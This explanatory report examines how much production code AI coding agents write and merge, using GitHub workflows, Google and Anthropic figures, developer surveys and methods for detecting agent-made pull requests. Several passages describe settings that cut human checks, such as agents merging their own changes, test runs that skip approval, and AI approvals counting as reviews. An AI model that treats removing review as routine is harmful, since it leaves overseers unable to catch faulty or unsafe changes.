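# How much production software AI coding agents write and merge

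## How does a code change reach production, and what can an AI agent's "share" of it mean?

An AI coding agent is a system that is given a software task, edits files, runs commands and tests, and can propose a finished change to a codebase. Developers began using such agents widely in 2025. Figures for how much software AI writes now come from companies, surveys and code-hosting platforms. They differ considerably, partly because some measure lines of code and others measure proposed or accepted changes. The meaning of a figure depends on the stage at which changes are counted.

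A repository holds a software project's files and the full history of changes to them. Production code is code that runs in a product or service people use, not experiments or one-off scripts. A change passes through several steps before it becomes production code, and AI tools can now do some of the work at each step. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform that hosts repositories, documents these steps in detail and sells a family of AI tools called Copilot.

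### From a task to a draft

In an invented example, a shop's checkout page rejects any postcode containing a space. A customer complains, and someone at the shop files an issue, which is a short written description of the problem. Before AI tools, a developer would take on the issue, find the faulty lines and type a fix.

Code completion changed this routine only a little. As a developer types, a completion tool suggests the next lines, which the developer accepts or rejects. The developer still chooses the file, decides what the fix should be and judges when it is done. The developer also does the clerical work that GitHub lists in *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*: creating a branch (a line of work separate from the main code), describing the edits, uploading them, proposing them to colleagues, getting a review and repeating the process.

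With a coding agent, the developer can assign the issue and turn to something else. GitHub's version, Copilot cloud agent, reads the repository, edits the code and runs tests in a temporary computing environment, then uploads the result to a branch. A team can also set it to start automatically, on a schedule or whenever someone files an issue. Each session stops after 59 minutes, and each task produces one proposed change in one repository. Other agents run longer. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes single runs of six hours or more by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often while the engineers were asleep.

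Some agents instead work inside the developer's editor. They change files on the developer's machine without asking about each line, and the developer may then record the edits under their own name. The repository's history can then look the same as if a person had typed everything.

### The commit, the pull request and the tests

A commit is one recorded set of edits to a repository, and it names an author. When Copilot cloud agent fixes the postcode bug, the commit names Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author, and it links to the session log, according to GitHub's *Application card*. The agent cannot write to the main code directly, so its work goes into a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits to the main code, open to review before anyone accepts it.

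Outside researchers have to rely on these traces. A pull request counts as agent-authored if account names, labels or commit notes show that a coding agent wrote the first draft. This definition can miss agents' work, since an agent in a developer's editor may leave no label.

The traces also change when a vendor redesigns its product. Until June 2026, GitHub's automatic release notes credited Copilot alone for a pull request that a developer had asked it to make. They now credit the developer as well (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). A March 2026 redesign affects the counts more. When a developer asked Copilot for help on an open pull request, Copilot used to open another pull request on top of it. By default, it now adds commits to the existing one (GitHub, *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, 2026). A count of agent-opened pull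 requests would drop after such a change even if the agents did the same work.

Next, continuous integration automatically builds and tests the proposed change. Developers used to repair whatever failed these tests themselves, but an agent can now do it on request. By default, GitHub doesn't run the tests on a Copilot pull request until a person clicks a button. Test scripts can have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub advises in *Review output from Copilot* that someone inspect the change first. Since March 2026, a repository's administrators have been able to turn off this approval step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). The tests then start without approval, which speeds up the work but removes one point at which a person would have looked at the change.

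Passing tests does not prove that a code change is sound. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in security-related changes may get past test suites and weaken a system without causing a visible failure. The agent may also have written the tests, as at OpenAI, where Lopopolo's team had Codex write both the product and its tests.

### What code review is for

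The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects, but review has other purposes too. Drawing on research from before the agent era, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists spreading knowledge through a team, bringing in newcomers, keeping colleagues aware of changes, and governance, which roughly means control over what gets into the code. A colleague who reads the postcode fix may notice that it works only for British addresses. She also learns how the checkout page handles addresses, which will help when the page next breaks.

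A developer who writes a fix by hand more or less understands it before review begins, and the reviewer becomes the second person who does. When an agent drafts the fix, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. Copilot can also comment on proposed changes, and an agent can edit the code in response to comments. This may well catch defects, but if no person takes part in the review, nobody on the team learns more about the checkout page from it.

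For counting purposes, human review means an approval, change request or comment that a person recorded on a pull request. Machine comments must be excluded because, as Agarwal and colleagues warn, they can inflate the apparent review effort. This definition misses colleagues who read the change carefully but recorded nothing, and it includes those who clicked "approve" without reading.

Independent review is a narrower category that includes only human review by someone who neither wrote the change nor told the agent to write it. Agarwal and colleagues compared agent-authored and human pull requests on GitHub and found that which group got more independent review depended on how they classed the developer who had started the agent. Agent changes got more than human ones if that developer counted as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counted as an author checking their own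 work. The second, stricter classification seems better for judging oversight, because a person who wrote the instructions is likely to share any misunderstanding that went into them.

### Who may merge

Merging a pull request means accepting it into the project's main code. Anyone with write permission to the repository can do this at any time unless the team adds a branch rule. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can use such a rule to require a chosen number of approvals from people with write permission before a merge, and to require that the automatic tests pass. Another setting cancels an approval if the proposed change is altered afterwards. Without it, someone could get a harmless change approved and then add different code before the merge. Administrators are exempt from these rules unless the team chooses to include them.

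Authors cannot approve their own pull requests on GitHub. A developer who assigns a task to Copilot also cannot approve the resulting pull request, according to *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. If a branch requires one human approval, the postcode fix therefore involves at least two people, one to ask for it and one to approve it. Without that rule, the developer who asked for the fix can merge it alone.

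In September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators count approvals from Copilot's review tool toward the number a pull request requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular files. GitHub still advises using AI review to supplement human review, not replace it. But where the option is on, a pull request can meet a one-approval rule without a human approval, and a researcher who counts approvals without checking who gave them will take the change to be human-reviewed.

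A merge can also happen without a click. GitHub's auto-merge feature, described in *Automatically merging a pull request*, merges a change once all required reviews and tests have passed. With Agent Merge, an agent also reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and, in GitHub's desktop app, merges it as soon as the rules allow. The agent has to wait for a person's approval if the rules require it, but if they require only passing tests, the only human decision left may be to turn the feature on. Merge authority, the permission to accept a change into the main code without anyone else's consent, therefore depends on the branch rules at least as much as on what the agent can do.

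Lopopolo describes how a small group at OpenAI built an internal product of about a million lines of code, none typed by hand, over five months and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. People could review a pull request but did not have to, and the agents often merged their own. From one prompt, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, fix it, open the pull request, respond to feedback, repair a failed build and merge the change, asking a person only when a decision needed human judgment. Lopopolo cautions against assuming this would work elsewhere without similar investment in the repository and its tools.

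### Release and revert

After a change is merged, somebody still has to release it to users, by installing the new version on the company's servers or publishing it for download. Many teams used to do this by hand, but scripts now do much of it, and agents can write those scripts too, as they did at OpenAI. A branch rule can also require a successful installation in a trial environment before the merge. Plenty of merged code never reaches the public. OpenAI's million-line product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so whether its code counts as production code depends on how strictly one reads "people use".

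If the postcode fix breaks something else, the team can revert it by merging a later change that undoes it. A revert is itself a change, so an agent can draft one just as a person can. The ease of reverting is part of the case for checking changes less beforehand. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes faster than people can attend to them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes. The argument also assumes that somebody notices the fault and that undoing the code undoes the harm. Reverting would probably undo the harm of a rejected postcode, but it can't undo the leak of a customer database.

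### One invented month

Suppose agents open 60 pull requests on a project in one month, and people open another 60. The project merges 40 of the agents' pull requests and 55 of the people's, 95 in all. The merged code totals 20,000 lines. Agents wrote 12,000 of them, developers accepted 3,000 from code completion, and developers typed the other 5,000. No human reviewed ten of the 40 merged agent pull requests. Every row in the table describes this same month.

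| Share | Calculation | Result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of opened pull requests | 60 of 120 | 50% | Authorship |
| Agents' share of merged pull requests | 40 of 95 | 42% | Authorship |
| Agents' share of merged lines | 12,000 of 20,000 | 60% | Authorship |
| AI's share of merged lines | 15,000 of 20,000 | 75% | Authorship |
| Unreviewed agent changes as a share of all merges | 10 of 95 | 11% | Oversight |
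| No-review rate for agent changes | 10 of 40 | 25% | Oversight |

It would be correct to report either that AI wrote 75% of the code or that agents made 42% of the changes. The agents' share falls from 50% of pull requests opened to 42% of those merged because they had a lower merge rate, the fraction of pull requests that merge. Theirs was 40 of 60, or 67%, against 92% for people. That calculation treats every unmerged pull request as a failure. If ten of the agents' 20 unmerged pull requests were still open at the end of the month, the rate among resolved ones would be 40 of 50, or 80%, so a merge rate means little unless the reader knows what happened to the rest.

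The share rises again, to 60%, when we count lines instead of pull requests. Agents' merged changes averaged 300 lines. If all the remaining lines came in through human pull requests, those averaged about 145 lines. Adding lines from code completion brings the total to 75%, but that total combines two ways of working. A developer accepted each completed line while typing but may have seen an agent's lines only as a finished block.

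Published figures belong in different rows of this table. Google's 75%, reported in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), is a share of new code, while GitHub's 40%, reported in Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026), is a share of pull requests that agents started. The two figures therefore can't be compared to show which company is ahead.

The four authorship shares don't measure whether anyone checked the code. AI would have written 75% of the lines whether people had reviewed all 40 agent changes or none of them. The two oversight shares do depend on review. The no-review rate is the fraction of merged pull requests with no recorded human review. It is 25% for agents and describes how the team treats their work. The other share, 11%, is the fraction of everything entering the project that was unchecked agent work. It would grow if agents opened more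 pull requests, even if the team's habits stayed the same.

Both oversight shares are calculated from the number of changes, regardless of their size. The ten unreviewed changes would make up 1% of the month's merged lines if they were 20-line corrections to documentation, but 30% if they were 600 lines each.

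## What share of new code do companies and surveys attribute to AI?

Google's 75% is the latest of several figures that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has given since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Surveys of developers across the industry give averages between 42% and 52%. Part of this gap probably reflects differences in how much companies use AI, and part comes from differences in what each source counts.

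### Google's figures since 2024

On an earnings call in October 2024, Pichai said that AI generated "more than a quarter" of all new code at Google and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* infers from the second part of his statement that no AI-generated code at Google reached production without human review. The figure had passed 30% by April 2025 and was 50% by autumn 2025. In April 2026 Pichai announced that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). It is unclear from this wording whether the engineer who approves a change is also the one who told the AI to write it.

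The April 2025 figure is the least reliable of the four and unsafe to use in a trend line, because news outlets disagreed about what Pichai had measured. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) describes it as the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) describes it as the share of all code written with AI's help, and adds that developers accepted AI suggestions in nearly a third of code changes. These three quantities can differ widely. If every engineer accepted one short suggestion in every change, the share of employees and the share of changes would both be 100%, but AI might have written 2% of the code.

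### What Google's published formula counts

Two Google engineers had published a definition a few months before Pichai's first figure. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that code completion accounted for 50% of code characters. They calculated the share as:

accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

In June 2024, Google put the AI share of its new code at about half, leaving copied and pasted text out of the denominator. In October, its CEO, Sundar Pichai, said the share was "more than a quarter". Google's developers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI in four months, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

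Pasted text could account for the difference. Suppose a developer accepts 100 characters from a completion tool, types another 100 and pastes in 200 from elsewhere. AI's share is 50% if pastes don't count and 25% if they do. Google's engineers later adopted a formula that counts pastes, except whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026, *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*). Over four weeks in March 2025, code completion's share was 28.7% by this formula and 70.6% with pastes left out. These figures imply that of every 100 characters counted, developers accepted about 29 from AI, typed 12 and pasted 59.

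So the same logs from the same month support both "AI writes 29% of our code" and "AI writes 71% of our code", and both are correct. The lower figure counts pasting as a way of writing code, while the higher one compares AI only with typing. Pichai gave figures close to 29% in late 2024 and early 2025, but he may not have used this formula. The 29% covers only code completion, while he spoke of all new code, so the match may be a coincidence.

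AI's share under this formula also depends on things that have little to do with how much of the work AI does. When Tabachnyk's team began reusing earlier responses from the model, so that suggestions came faster and changed less as a developer typed, AI's share rose by 41% in relative terms. The formula also has no term for deletions, so if a developer accepts a suggestion of average length (62 characters) and deletes it a minute later, those characters still count toward AI's share.

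Both versions of the formula count suggestions that a developer accepts in an editor, so neither fits a coding agent, which writes code without offering such suggestions. Semafor reported that Pichai called Google's workflow "truly agentic" when he announced the 75%, so that figure presumably includes code that agents wrote outright. If so, Google must be counting more than its old definition covered. Pichai didn't specify whether he was counting characters, lines or changes.

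Google may stop publishing the percentage of its code that AI writes. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October 2026 that Pichai considers the percentage no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead. As the share approaches 100%, it has little room to change from year to year. But without it, people outside the company would lose the one figure that Google had been giving out regularly.

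### Anthropic and the 90% forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. He did not limit the forecast to his own company. The forecast was bold even for Anthropic, where Claude's share of merged code had been in the low single digits until February 2025.

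Six months later Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Then, in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, though not uniformly. Several news articles reported the 90% as a company-wide figure.

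Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* is the most detailed challenge to that claim. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic in the autumn of 2025. It accepted that the share was around 90% on some teams, but thought these were a minority. It also thought the overall share would be closer to 90% counting all code that was of any use, including scripts run once and thrown away. But it objected that most people don't have throwaway scripts in mind when they hear "90% of the code".

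Redwood estimated the 50% figure from Amodei's public remarks and private conversations, including some with Anthropic employees, without counting lines of code. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's later statements that the share rose from low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share must have passed 50% at some point between those dates, and autumn 2025 is about halfway.

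In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at between 70% and 90%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their…*. Cherny had also said that Claude wrote all of his own code, which is easier to believe because he has direct knowledge of his own work.

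Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged. This is the share of all lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic says the figure may be too low because its system for attributing lines has gaps, and because the total includes files that other software generated automatically, which no person wrote either.

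An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, of every 100 merged lines, Anthropic credits 82 to Claude, and the other 18 include three that Claude also wrote and eight that came from an automatic generator. Claude then wrote 85 of the 92 lines that either a person or Claude could have written, which is 92%. The leadership's public estimate is 90% or more, but it includes scripts and experimental code, which Redwood had objected to. This estimate is easy to confuse with the measured share. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) has the estimate in its headline and the measured 80% further down.

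Amodei's forecast did not come true on time. Six months after he made it, AI's share of merged lines was probably about half, even at Anthropic. After fourteen months, Anthropic's share was above 80%, and whether it had reached 90% depends on how one counts automatically generated files. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would take nine to fifteen months to come true at Anthropic, which looks roughly right. The forecast was less accurate for software in general, since developers elsewhere were still reporting a share of about half in mid-2026.

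### Eight times as many lines

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality.

With an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, AI's share can go from almost nothing to 80% without people writing any less. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, would merge 800 by mid-2026, at least 640 of them written by Claude. The remaining lines, up to 160 a day, could exceed the engineer's entire output two years earlier. Many of them are probably automatically generated, though, since some Anthropic staff say they have stopped writing code altogether.

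Some of the growth is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Those fixes count fully toward AI's share, though they didn't replace code that a person was about to write.

It is harder to say how much faster the engineers work. Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI. Anthropic suspects this is somewhat high, partly because the research group METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Redwood had guessed in 2025 that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because it lets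 people easily produce a lot of code of very little value. A reader of Redwood's post objected that merged code has to meet a team's standards, so a gain that small would mean those standards had collapsed, and expected a gain of at least four times. Anthropic's poll result is closer to the reader's estimate, but it is based on employees' impressions of their own work.

Google has a more careful estimate, though for an older and simpler tool. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who began using an AI editing feature during 2024 with 18,000 who did not, and adjusted for differences between the two groups. Developers who adopted the feature submitted 17.5% more changes per month. The feature makes small edits on request and isn't an agent, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. At about the same time, Google was attributing a quarter or more of its new code to AI, which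 shows that AI's share of code can differ widely from the gain in output.

### Microsoft, Meta, Snap and OpenAI

Other companies have given figures with less explanation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce has given a similar figure, according to Nolan. Nadella's figure dates from before developers used agents widely, so it is a poor guide to Microsoft's current share. The 40% figure from Microsoft's GitHub is newer, but it is a share of pull requests rather than of code.

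Semafor reported that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reached 65% AI-generated code in April 2026 and immediately cut its planned headcount. It also reported that Meta aims to reach a share similar to Google's 75% by the middle of 2026, but according to the trade press, Meta's target is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If those engineers only just met the target, the others used no AI, and every engineer wrote the same amount of code, AI would be involved in about 49% of Meta's code.

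An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built its million-line product without typing any of the code. These examples cover one person and one team rather than the whole company, and people who have stopped typing code are more likely to announce it than people who haven't.

| Company | Date | Share | Counted as AI's | Out of |
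|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, completion only | June 2024 | 50% | Accepted characters | Typed and accepted characters |
| Google, completion only | March 2025 | 28.7% | Accepted characters | Typed, accepted and most pasted characters |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | "AI-generated" code, unit not given | All new code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude | All lines merged to production |
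| Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% | AI-generated code, unit not given | The company's code |
| Snap | April 2026 | 65% | AI-generated code, unit not given | New code |

All six figures come from the companies themselves. Their repositories are mostly private, so outsiders can't repeat the counts, and Redwood's estimate for Anthropic is the closest to an outside check on any of them. Researchers can examine public code, though, and a study published in *Science* in January 2026 estimated that AI had written about 29% of Python functions by US developers on GitHub, and less in other countries, as Nolan reported. That estimate is independent, but it covers only public Python projects and doesn't directly measure AI's share of code at Google or Anthropic.

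### What developers report

DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, asks developers how much of their code is AI-authored, meaning that AI generated it "without major human rewrites". In the second quarter of 2026, the average across more than 400 companies was 51.9%, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). The median was around 50% regardless of organization size. DX assumes that developers answer by thinking about how often they hand work to AI, so it treats the results as estimates of the workload they delegate rather than literal measurements of code.

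The previous quarter's average was 27.4%, so the share rose by almost 25 percentage points in three months. DX credits newer models, better tools, growing experience and company mandates to use AI. Mandates get people to use AI more, but they also give people a reason to say that they do. DX's data on pull requests, which come from software logs rather than people's answers, changed more slowly. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the median pull request at the same companies grew 64%, from 44 lines to 72. This is consistent with AI writing more of the code and with AI writing longer code, but it can't confirm the jump in a single quarter.

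Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. It asked what share of the code they had committed or contributed in 2025 was generated or significantly assisted by AI. The 979 who answered gave an average of 42%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). They expected the share to rise to 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. Counting code that AI significantly assisted with, as well as code it generated, raises the average, and so does surveying only people who had used AI at work in the past year.

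*AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that AI generated 47% of new code, based on a 2026 survey of developers by JetBrains, which makes code editors. Cross doesn't give the number of respondents or the question they were asked, so it is unclear whether the 47% includes code that AI only helped with. The figure is consistent with the other two surveys but adds little support for them.

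Managers give higher numbers. Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology decision-makers for New Relic, which makes monitoring software. All worked at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering. Two-thirds of them said AI had generated or significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of weekly code, EconoTimes reported. Their figures are likely to be higher than those from developers in general, because they were estimating other people's work and their companies were chosen for having adopted AI.

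### Why the surveys come out lower

Timing explains some of the difference. Sonar's 42% is an average for all of 2025, and it isn't far below Google's own figure for that autumn, which was 50%, or Redwood's estimate for Anthropic, which was about the same. It is much further below Anthropic's figure for May 2026. But timing can't explain DX's result, which is about 30 points lower than Anthropic's from the same quarter.

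Surveys probably report a lower share than Anthropic partly because they average people's answers, while Anthropic divides the total lines written by AI by the total lines merged. On a team of two, for example, one developer might merge 900 lines, 90% of them written by AI, while the other merges 100 lines, 10% of them written by AI. If both answer a survey accurately, their average is 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the team's 1,000 lines, or 82%. A survey will report a lower share than a count of lines whenever the people who use AI most also merge the most code. This is likely to be common, since AI tends to write longer code than people do.

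The workplaces themselves also differ. Anthropic's engineers build the tool they use, know how it behaves and get new models before the public does. They also have a professional reason to try it on everything, because using it helps them find its faults. A developer at a bank or a hospital may be working on a system decades older than the tool, under rules about what can be shared with an outside AI service. None of the surveys separates this effect from the arithmetic, so we can't tell how much of the 30 points comes from each.

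### Reasons to doubt the figures in both directions

The companies with the highest shares sell AI. Anthropic and Google both market coding agents to other businesses, and saying that they use AI for most of their own code is good advertising. Investors are another audience. McKenna (2024), reporting on the earnings call where Pichai gave his first figure, noted that critics had accused technology companies of talking up the benefits of their AI spending without showing any effect on productivity or savings. Giving a percentage of code is an easy way to answer that criticism. Redwood Research pointed out that Amodei had a further incentive, because a high figure would vindicate his forecast and support his view that AI is progressing quickly.

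TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. DX warns that developers may overstate their use when they think it counts in their favor. This inflates survey answers, and the same incentive can raise the actual share of AI-written lines if people give AI tasks they could have done as quickly themselves.

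However, several ways of counting miss some of AI's work. Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines. Under Google's paste-inclusive formula, code that a developer pastes into the editor from a chatbot lowers AI's share, because it is added to the denominator but not the numerator. Developers may forget code that an agent wrote unsupervised, and DX says its own survey probably undercounts fully autonomous work.

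These errors affect different figures, so they don't simply cancel out. People can exaggerate most easily in spoken remarks, where nobody has to say what they are counting. At Anthropic, "absolutely true" in 2025 and "pretty much 100%" in January 2026 both went beyond what the company or outsiders would support when pressed. Redwood advised discounting such remarks and trusting precise statements in formal documents, where more people check the wording. By that standard, Anthropic's figure of over 80% deserves more confidence than Google's 75%, even though it is higher, because Anthropic defined both the numerator and the denominator, and the errors it disclosed would make the true share larger. Google's 75% is good evidence that AI now generates most of the company's new code, but Google didn't specify a unit, so the figure can't support much more than that.

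## How many pull requests on GitHub do agents open?

In September 2026, coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, or 110 million, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). The share was 17% in March. GitHub's figure covers everyone who uses the platform, whereas Google's and Anthropic's figures each cover one employer's code.

### What GitHub counted

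According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, the count includes any pull request whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect, no matter how much of the draft a developer later rewrote. A fix that a developer wrote by hand probably doesn't count, even if an agent repaired the failing tests. Developers may have opened some of the counted pull requests themselves, so "opened by agents" is a loose description of what GitHub measured.

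About 87% of the agent-drafted pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. The number of files changed is only a rough guide to size, but there is no sign here that agents reached 40% by making many trivial edits.

Agents' share of pull requests began to grow quickly around June. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub credited better models, wider use of agent tools and more work in the cloud, without saying which mattered most. NEWSru.co.il's *Более 40% запросов в GitHub делают ИИ-агенты* (2026) links the jump to agents that began working in the cloud for several days at a time. Because the share rose so late in the year, agents' share for the whole year must be well below 40%.

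GitHub said agents opened about six times as many pull requests in September as in March, which implies about 18 million in March. The Information, as relayed by Claw Times (2026), gave a similar figure of more than 17 million for March, up from roughly 4 million in September 2025. If all these numbers are right, the monthly number of agent pull requests grew about 27-fold in a year.

### Public and private repositories

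GitHub's count of agent pull requests may include those in private repositories, which outsiders can't check. EconoTimes notes that the report's activity totals "generally" include both public and private repositories, but the agent count could be an exception.

The total number of public pull requests on GitHub can be estimated fairly well from one agent's count and share. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks the marks that agents leave on public GitHub. In its December edition, marks from Anthropic's Claude Code appeared on about 1.9 million public pull requests in the latest full week, and on 17.5% of all those created on November 30. These figures imply about 11 million public pull requests a week, or 47 million a month, from people, agents and other software combined. The same calculation with late-October figures from Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) gives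 about 35 million a month.

GitHub's count of 110 million agent pull requests is more than twice the larger of these totals. Unless Amplifying has missed most of public GitHub, the count includes private repositories, where agents opened most of their pull requests. Outside researchers therefore see only a small part of what agents do, and that part may not be typical of the rest.

### The other pull requests grew too

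The share and the volume give a rough count of the pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent. The September count is an upper limit because the share that month was "over" 40%.

| Pull requests | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first draft | About 18 million | 110 million |
| No detected agent | About 90 million | At most 165 million |
| All | About 108 million | At most 275 million |

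If agents' share of pull requests was exactly 40%, pull requests without a detected agent grew by 84% in six months. If it was 45%, they grew by about half. They would have stayed level only if agents' share had reached 55%, which GitHub is unlikely to have described as "over 40%". So agents gained share while the number of other pull requests also grew.

One possible reason is that many of the other pull requests also came from agents. GitHub calls its figure a lower bound because it can't recognize every agent, NEWSru.co.il reports. As an extreme case, suppose that none of the 90 million other pull requests in March came from agents, and that the number made without agents didn't grow after that. Up to 75 million of September's other pull requests would then be undetected agent work, and agents' true share would be about two-thirds. This isn't an estimate, since March surely had undetected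 agent work too.

There are also ordinary explanations. Developers may be working faster with code completion, or using an agent for part of a change they started themselves. More people are writing software. NEWSru.co.il reports that the number of public repositories in mining, construction, health care and agriculture has multiplied since 2022. The group without a detected agent presumably also includes older kinds of automation. GitHub's totals can't show how much each contributed.

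### How a researcher detects an agent

If an agent writes the postcode fix from the earlier example, whether an outsider can tell depends on which agent the developer used and how.

The clearest trace of an agent is its bot account. When a developer assigns an issue to Copilot, the agent opens the pull request under its own name, so anyone can search for that account's pull requests and get an exact count. Tianzhou (2026) counted public pull requests from bot accounts over 30 days in February and March 2026 for *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*. Copilot had opened 88,943, the agent Devin 2,847 and Google's agent Jules 2,550. Tianzhou warns that this method misses every pull request with an agent's code that a developer submits from a personal account. The omission is large, since OpenAI's Codex, which Amplifying has to recognize by other marks, was producing at least 135,000 public pull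 requests a week that spring.

Some agents leave a trace in the pull request itself. Copilot's branch names begin with "copilot/", and some pull requests carry a label such as "codex". These traces can identify Codex's work even though Codex doesn't sign its commits. But a user can remove the trace in the branch name by changing the prefix that Codex gives its branches.

A third trace is a line in the commit message. Claude Code normally adds one that names Claude as co-author, while the developer remains the author. The line will be missing if the developer turns this feature off or commits the agent's code by hand. It can also be lost at the merge. Many teams "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one, and this removes the agent's attribution, according to Amplifying's *Methodology*.

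Configuration files are the weakest evidence that an agent wrote a particular change. Files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md hold instructions for agents, such as how to run a project's tests. Their presence shows that somebody prepared the repository for an agent, but not that an agent wrote the postcode fix. AGENTS.md doesn't identify the agent either, since two dozen tools now use that file name.

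*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) combined all four kinds of trace into 196 rules covering 63 agents. Two people then checked each item by hand in random samples of what the rules had flagged. One of the 398 pull requests was a false alarm, as were eight of the 397 commits. Another 19 commits were borderline, mostly small automatic fixes.

False alarms are therefore rare, and nearly all the error comes from missed agent work. Of the 34 agents that Amplifying tracks, 12 leave no public mark that it can detect, including Windsurf and Google's Gemini CLI. Unlike outside researchers, GitHub can identify Copilot's cloud sessions without a public label because it runs them itself. But it can't identify an agent this way when the agent runs on a developer's laptop and uploads code under the developer's name.

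Robbes and colleagues label an entire squashed commit AI-assisted if it came from an agent's pull request, even though a person may have written some of it. This can inflate the counts, but they accept the imprecision because the pull request often shows more clearly than the commit where the code came from.

### Which agents leave the most marks

Amplifying publishes weekly counts for six agents. The August column below comes from an earlier edition of its report, *State of the Coding Agent Market* (August 2026).

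| Agent | Week of August 17 | Week of October 19 | Week of November 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 514,000 | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Codex | 172,000 | 334,000 | 286,000 |
| Cursor | 89,000 | 128,000 | 107,000 |
| Jules | 22,800 | 27,000 | 9 |
| Copilot | 14,000 | 13,000 | 170 |
| Devin | 7,800 | 8,700 | 14,800 |
| Total | About 820,000 | About 2.1 million | About 2.3 million |

Claude Code's share of these marked pull requests rose from 63% in August to about 82% in November. In September 2025, Codex had been ahead, with 82,000 a week to Claude Code's 7,700.

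These shares count only visible work, so they depend heavily on each vendor's default settings. Amplifying points out that an agent that signs everything looks far bigger than one that barely signs, even if people use the two equally. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, signed almost nothing before February 2026 and then began marking roughly a million commits a month. Much of that increase came from the change in labeling rather than from greater use.

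Counts for agents with bot accounts are exact, at least in principle, but counts that rely on signatures are estimates. Amplifying warns that estimates in the millions can vary by 30% to 40% between runs, though it considers its weekly series more stable. Variation of that size is too small to explain Claude Code's threefold rise between August and October.

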